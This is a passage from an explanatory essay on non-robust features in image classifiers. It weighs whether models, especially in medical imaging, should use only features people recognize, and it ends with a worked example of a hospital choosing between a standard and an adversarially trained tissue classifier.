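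More recent work has mostly refined how location is used. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) penalizes a network when the most important half of its saliency map falls outside the areas that experts marked as diseased. An adjustable weight balances this penalty against diagnostic accuracy. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) uses separate boxes for each disease, so that a box for one abnormality can't be used to justify the diagnosis of another. It doesn't require the map to fill the box, because that would teach the network to treat the healthy tissue inside as evidence. Both methods work with coarse maps of regions, so they can't distinguish a visible lesion from a faint pattern in the same place.

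Human annotations are also expensive. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) describes several methods that instead use the network's own saliency maps during training. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), which trains systems to imitate demonstrated actions, replaces human annotations with maps from a model that processes images and text. This makes it easier to collect many maps, but the network learns from a machine's estimate of what matters, which may differ from human judgment.

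### Can an explanation be faithful and meaningful?

Ilyas and colleagues wrote that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations of their decisions cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network used. If the network used a pattern people can't recognize, a faithful explanation has to include it. An explanation that leaves it out may be easier to understand, but it is incomplete.

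The argument works well against attempts to clean up saliency maps after training. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, which usually produces a sharper-looking map than the ordinary gradient. But as Srinivas and colleagues point out, this map is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, which may use different features from the original. They also cite research showing that some methods produce striking maps that hardly depend on the network. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argued that researchers have to change how they train the network, not only how they display its gradients.

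The claim is too strong as a general rule. It assumes that people can't understand fragile patterns, but a pattern can be both fragile and understandable. If Springer and colleagues are right, many non-robust features are small pieces of visible shapes, and an explanation could point to one, such as the texture of a dog's nose. People can also learn to recognize a pattern, as ophthalmologists did with differences between male and female retinas.

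An explanation can also be given in words. "The network relies partly on detail too fine to see, and its accuracy falls by ten points without that detail" could be both true and easy to understand. But it would not let a doctor check the evidence in a particular scan, and people often want an explanation for that purpose. The claim holds best for explanations meant to show a person, in the image itself, everything that led to the decision.

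### Sensitivity and reliance

A gradient-based saliency map measures a network's sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the image changed. A network relies on a pattern to the extent that the pattern contributes to its answers on ordinary photographs. A noisy saliency map therefore doesn't prove that a network relies on non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues drew the same distinction when they separated brittleness alone from the use of predictive features.

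In Goh's earlier example of a feature that mixes a useful and a useless pattern, the useless pattern has 20 times the weight of the useful one but only a hundredth of its standard deviation. The useless pattern accounts for 400/401 of the squared gradient, or 99.8%, so a saliency map would show almost nothing else. But on ordinary photographs it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the feature, and none of the feature's ability to predict the class.

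Very robust networks can also produce noisy maps. The most heavily regularized networks of Srinivas and colleagues were insensitive even to changes that distinguish one photograph from another, and their gradients looked no more meaningful than those of weakly robust networks. A clean map doesn't prove that a network relies on the object, since the map may show the background.

To find out whether a network relies on a pattern, researchers have to change or remove it and measure how accuracy on photographs changes. But the network may fail on an altered image because it has never seen one like it. One way to reduce this problem is to exchange the pattern between photographs, as Moayeri and colleagues did with backgrounds. Researchers can see a background, but they would have to isolate a non-robust feature from everything else in the same pixels before they could exchange it.

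## Should models use only features people recognize?

The demand that a model use only features people recognize comes in at least three strengths:

- **Perceive:** a model may use a pattern only if people can see it.
- **Identify:** a model may use a pattern only if people can also say what it is and which class it indicates.
- **Judge relevant:** a model may use a pattern only if people already think it should count toward the label.

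Each version is stricter than the one before, as four patterns from the experiments show.

| Pattern | Can people see it? | Can they identify it? | Do they judge it relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat's ears | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water around a ship | Yes | Yes | No |
| More vessel branches in male retinas, before anyone taught ophthalmologists to look for them | Yes | No | No |
| The faint patterns in the relabelled images | Mostly not | No | No |

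The loosest version rules out only the last row, and the strictest allows only the ears. The strictest version also depends on what people believe today, so it rules out a good sign of disease until doctors accept it.

Researchers seldom object to a pattern just because people would not use it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers about correlations that researchers did not want their models to use. In 44% of the papers, researchers worried that the correlation would not hold in new data. In 36%, they considered it irrelevant to the task, in 28% they thought it could cause harm, and in 18% they objected that a person would not use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% relied on the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

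The demand that models use only features people recognize is largely about reliability, and recognition matters because it may be a sign that a feature is reliable. A separate objection is that using some features harms people. Amazon's tool for screening job applicants marked down women's résumés because it had been trained mostly on men's. Marking them down would be unfair even if the pattern were stable and everyone could see it.

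### The argument for the demand

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A pattern people do not recognize may stop predicting the class when conditions change.
2. An attacker may be able to alter it without anyone noticing.
3. Someone who has to act on the model's answer cannot check whether the pattern was a good reason for it.
4. A model that people depend on should work in new conditions, resist attack and allow such checks.
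5. Therefore, such a model should use only features people recognize.

Ilyas and colleagues support a weaker conclusion, that a model will be both robust and interpretable only if researchers build "human priors" into its training. In their view, a classifier that uses non-robust features has not malfunctioned, because a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. People decide which changes count as small, so they have to build that standard into the training.

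*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) goes further and treats useful but non-robust features as the ones to remove. In the models it analyses, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from non-robust features. The paper leaves open how to find the harmful ones and how to replace them with robust features without losing accuracy. However, it is concerned with fragile features, and people can recognize some of those.

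Some writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, take the 2019 finding as a sign that networks divide up the world differently from people. If so, someone might correctly describe what a network does without grasping it intuitively. These writers would therefore put less effort into interpreting finished networks by intuition and more into training networks that are robust and understandable from the start. The finding supports this view for image classifiers, but extending it to AI systems in general is a large extrapolation. The difference between networks and people may also be smaller than it looks if many non-robust features are pieces of visible shapes, as Springer and colleagues proposed.

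### Checking the premises

Unrecognized patterns sometimes fail when conditions change, as they did on four of the five corrupted medical collections that Mouton and colleagues tested. But those patterns were also fragile. Networks that identified race from X-rays used patterns nobody could name and still scored well on patients from other hospitals.

Patterns that people recognize can fail too. Bell and Wang describe a network that Zech and colleagues trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from three American hospitals. The network learned to find a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so it helped the network predict how common the disease was. Anyone can see such a token, so it passes the two looser versions of the demand. It fails only the strictest, which a doctor could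 enforce only after finding out that the network used the token.

Attackers can, by definition, manipulate non-robust features with tiny changes to the input, but they can't do this to every unrecognized feature. For example, tiny changes to an image's pixels cannot add a branch to a blood vessel, whether or not doctors know what the branch indicates.

Removing every non-robust feature would not stop all attacks either. Crawford and colleagues distinguish attacks on predictive features from attacks on the blind spots of one particular network, and the blind spots would remain. Buckner describes another attack, in which glasses with a printed pattern made a face-recognition network identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. People can see the pattern, so the loosest version of the demand would allow a network to use it.

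Only the premise about checking concerns whether people recognize a feature. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was correct for the hospital's records because doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. The researchers could catch the problem because asthma was a named entry in the data. If the same association had been hidden in a faint pattern in an X-ray, nobody could have found it by inspection.

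Still, a doctor can sometimes check the answer instead of the reason for it. If a network marks a spot on a scan, a radiologist can look at the spot or order another test. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, compares such a system to a spellchecker, whose suggestions a writer can confirm independently. Chan would allow doctors to use unexplained systems only when they can check the output this way, or for patients in desperate need. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviewed the arguments on both sides and similarly found a strong case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

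*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations of a system's reasoning can still make doctors and AI more accurate together, which is a good reason to provide them. But a doctor can't learn about a fragile pattern from an explanation that leaves it out, so such explanations only partly address the worry about checking.

The experiments therefore support worries about changed conditions and attacks mainly when a model relies on fragile or unstable patterns, which researchers can test for directly. Whether people recognize a feature matters in itself when someone has to judge the reason for an answer and cannot check the answer independently.

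### The argument against the demand

Opponents of the demand start from different premises:

1. If a pattern keeps predicting correctly in new data, that is evidence that it carries real information.
2. Human perception is one instrument among many, and a limited one.
3. A rule that admits only recognized patterns would prevent people from discovering new ones.
4. Therefore, people should judge a pattern by how well it predicts, whether or not they recognize it.

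In 2019, Alex John London made the best-known case for putting accuracy first in medicine. As *"Just" accuracy?* summarizes his argument, doctors often cannot explain how a treatment works, and this harms neither their practice nor their patients' rights. The standard example is lithium, which doctors prescribe to stabilize mood although nobody knows exactly why it works. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this position reliabilism and describes it as based on an argument from consistency: doctors should hold a model to the same standard of evidence as any other medical intervention.

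The comparison with drugs supports a demanding standard, though. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, whereas an X-ray depends on the machine and the person operating it. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, based on evidence from patients. By the same standard, a classifier's accuracy at one hospital would justify using it at that hospital for the task tested. London himself proposed limiting such systems to tasks for which tests have established their accuracy.

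Other replies to London raise concerns besides reliability. Chan argues that a doctor who cannot explain a decision gives less respectful and less effective care, even if the AI system is reliable. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedures require explanations when an AI system helps allocate medical resources. A patient who loses a place on a waiting list may be owed a reason specific to their case, which a good accuracy score does not provide. Neither argument requires a model to avoid every unrecognized feature, but both make such features harder to defend when a decision needs a justification.

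Buckner's main example of a problem where models may benefit from features people don't recognize is protein folding, the way a chain of amino acids takes up its three-dimensional shape. In 2018 the deep-learning system AlphaFold predicted these shapes much more accurately than earlier methods, which relied on principles that scientists could understand. Buckner suggests that such networks may use "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns spread over the whole chain, and compares these to non-robust features. The comparison is speculative, as he says, since nobody had shown that the patterns were fragile in the sense defined in 2019. Even so, requiring models to use only features people recognize would have ruled out a better method of predicting protein shapes because people could not follow it.

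Bell and Wang add that "what a person would use" is not one fixed standard. Most psychological research has studied people in rich Western countries, and some findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the tests elsewhere. And in many fields, the model is meant to do better than people.

None of this shows that a given unrecognized pattern is trustworthy, since it may be an artifact. Buckner says that whether science should rely on such patterns depends on their origin and on the purpose they would serve.

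Requiring models to use only features people recognize would limit discovery less than it seems to, because researchers could follow the rule in the clinic and ignore it in the laboratory. A network free to use any pattern led researchers to discover differences between male and female retinas. Once people knew about those differences, a second model could have used them and still met the version of the rule that asks for identifiable patterns. The rule would still delay the use of new patterns in the clinic and exclude any useful ones that nobody ever identifies.

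### Why both sides cite the 2019 finding

The relabelling experiments showed that patterns people do not recognize can predict the class of new photographs. Opponents of limiting models to recognizable features can cite this as evidence that the patterns carry information. Supporters of the limit can reply that the new photographs came from the same source as the old ones. Both are right, because a feature's usefulness, E[y · f(x)], is an average over images from one source and can be quite different for another.

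Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for most of its sickest patients, and the machine leaves a faint trace on the image. The trace appears on 90% of sick patients' X-rays and 10% of healthy patients' X-rays, and there are equal numbers of each. Let f be +1 if the trace is there and −1 if not, and let y be +1 for sick and −1 for healthy. Then y · f(x) is +1 for 90% of the images and −1 for the rest, so the usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At another hospital, also with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, one patient in ten is X-rayed on the portable machine regardless of health, so the usefulness is 0. Researchers who test only on new images from the first hospital will keep measuring about 0.8, however many they test.

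Testing for robustness doesn't fill this gap, because the attacked images come from the same source.

The same limit applies to a cat's ears if the test photographs are the only evidence. But people know more about ears than they could learn from those photographs. They have seen cats indoors and outdoors, in paintings and in the dark, and they know that ears are part of the animal and not an effect of the camera. The best reason to prefer recognized features is that people often know when those patterns will hold, which a test on one source of data cannot show. Recognition adds little where people lack that knowledge, as with the metal token before Zech's group found it.

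### Testing, tracing and teaching

If recognition is partly a stand-in for stability, researchers can test stability instead. They can try a model at several hospitals, with different machines and groups of patients, and under realistic attacks. Choosing the conditions is difficult. Bell and Wang point out that no pattern holds in every possible dataset, because the possible datasets include some where it fails. Yet researchers who call for generalization rarely specify which new conditions they mean. Bell and Wang cite a proposal to have the tests set by groups with different interests, including the people who will use the model, but those tests would still cover only changes that somebody thought of.

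Researchers can also trace a pattern to its origin, as Buckner recommends doing before discarding it as an artifact. The retina work of Delavari and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, shows how slow this can be. From pictures of what influenced their network, they listed 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, and nine were statistically significant. Five of those nine remained significant in another 400 photographs.

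The differences also shrank. In the first 100 photographs, male eyes had about 50 more vessel branches than female eyes on average, but in the next 400 they had only about 16 more. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers test many ideas on a small sample and keep the ones that look best. The smaller difference is a weak clue. Someone who saw one male and one female eye, and always guessed that the one with more branches was male, would be right about 58% of the time.

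A third option is to teach people the pattern, which could satisfy the demand without removing anything from the model. Delavari's group tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw a male and a female eye side by side and tried to choose the male one. Training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice trials with feedback.

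| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to work on determining the sex of day-old chicks, which people had thought took long experience. Once researchers pointed out a simple distinguishing feature, beginners quickly matched the professionals. Finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it.

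These percentages are comparable with a network's AUC, because participants had to tell the male eye from the female one in each pair, and AUC is the chance that a network ranks such a pair correctly. The group's own network scored 0.66 on one collection and 0.73 on another, so people had matched it or come close. Poplin's network scored 0.97. Training took people about a third of the way from guessing to that score, although they and Poplin's network saw different photographs. People can therefore be trained and still not recognize much of what a strong model uses.

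Words may also be a poor way to teach some patterns. Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues built a system that teaches with pictures instead (*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, 2025). It takes a picture from one category and uses an image generator to make the smallest change that would move it into another, while keeping the individual the same. A student can then compare the two pictures. The researchers tried the system in six areas, including butterfly species, medical images and simulated black holes. The method suits differences that are subtle but visible, because a change too faint to see would stay invisible in the generated picture unless someone amplified it.

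The remaining alternative is to restrict features only where an attack or a change of conditions is likely. Mouton and colleagues similarly recommend avoiding non-robust features where safety and interpretation matter most and the images are likely to change, and keeping them where the goal is the highest possible accuracy on familiar images. This approach requires predicting when images will change, which hospitals can't always do.

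### A hospital with two classifiers

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two classifiers for microscope images of tissue, whose scores are those Mouton's group reported on PathMNIST. The standard network scores 88.6% on ordinary images and 24.9% on corrupted ones, while the adversarially trained network scores 76.1% and 45.8%. Assume for simplicity that every type of tissue is equally common.

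None of the three versions of the demand settles the choice. The loosest version counts against the standard network, which probably gets some of its extra accuracy from patterns nobody can see. But the hospital cannot show that the robust network uses only visible patterns, because robustness does not guarantee that. If the hospital requires patterns that pathologists can identify, or ones they already judge relevant, both networks fail because nobody can list what either one uses. Training a new network to look only at marked regions would not solve the problem, since it could still use a faint texture inside them. Applied strictly, the demand leaves the hospital with no classifier. If the hospital treats it only as a preference and chooses the more human-like network, it will get about 125 more errors in every 1,000 ordinary images.

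The hospital would learn more by testing both networks on its own slides with known diagnoses. About 450 slides would be enough to measure an accuracy near 88% to within three percentage points. The test set should include slides from every scanner and staining batch in use, and some from another hospital if the hospital plans to share the system.

The hospital also has to consider when corrupted images will occur. With a steady 5% of images corrupted, the standard network would be right 85.4% of the time and the robust one 74.6%. But a faulty scanner may instead spoil every image for two weeks. The standard network would still have the better average over the year, 86.1% against 74.9%, but during those two weeks it would misclassify three out of four images, and the robust network more than half. Neither is fit for use in that period, so whichever network the hospital buys, it needs a way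 to notice the fault and stop. It should also repeat the test after any change of scanner, stain or software.

Running both networks and sending the images they disagree on to a pathologist sounds like a good compromise, but it would be a lot of work, because their accuracies imply that they disagree on at least one ordinary image in eight. On corrupted images they must disagree on at least one in five, so a sudden rise in disagreement might be a sign of corrupted images.

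Attacks matter less if the image files never leave the hospital's control, and more if outsiders can submit images, particularly outsiders who would gain from a certain diagnosis. The standard network would be a poor choice in the second case, because its accuracy under attack was close to zero.

Once a network is in use, people can begin tracing the sources of its unfamiliar features and teaching others to recognize them. Pathologists could study the slides that only the standard network classifies correctly. If its advantage comes from one laboratory's stain, the hospital should expect to lose that advantage when the stain changes. If it comes from the tissue, the pathologists may have found a diagnostic sign worth learning.

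These considerations favour the standard network for a hospital where a pathologist examines every slide and the scanners are stable and monitored. The pathologist can confirm or reject the network's answers independently, which is the condition Chan sets. Neither network is good enough to issue diagnoses alone, even though the robust one has clearer saliency maps. Between these cases, the choice depends partly on what doctors value. Mouton and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would prefer the more accurate model or the more interpretable and stable one, and they suggest asking clinicians in realistic settings.
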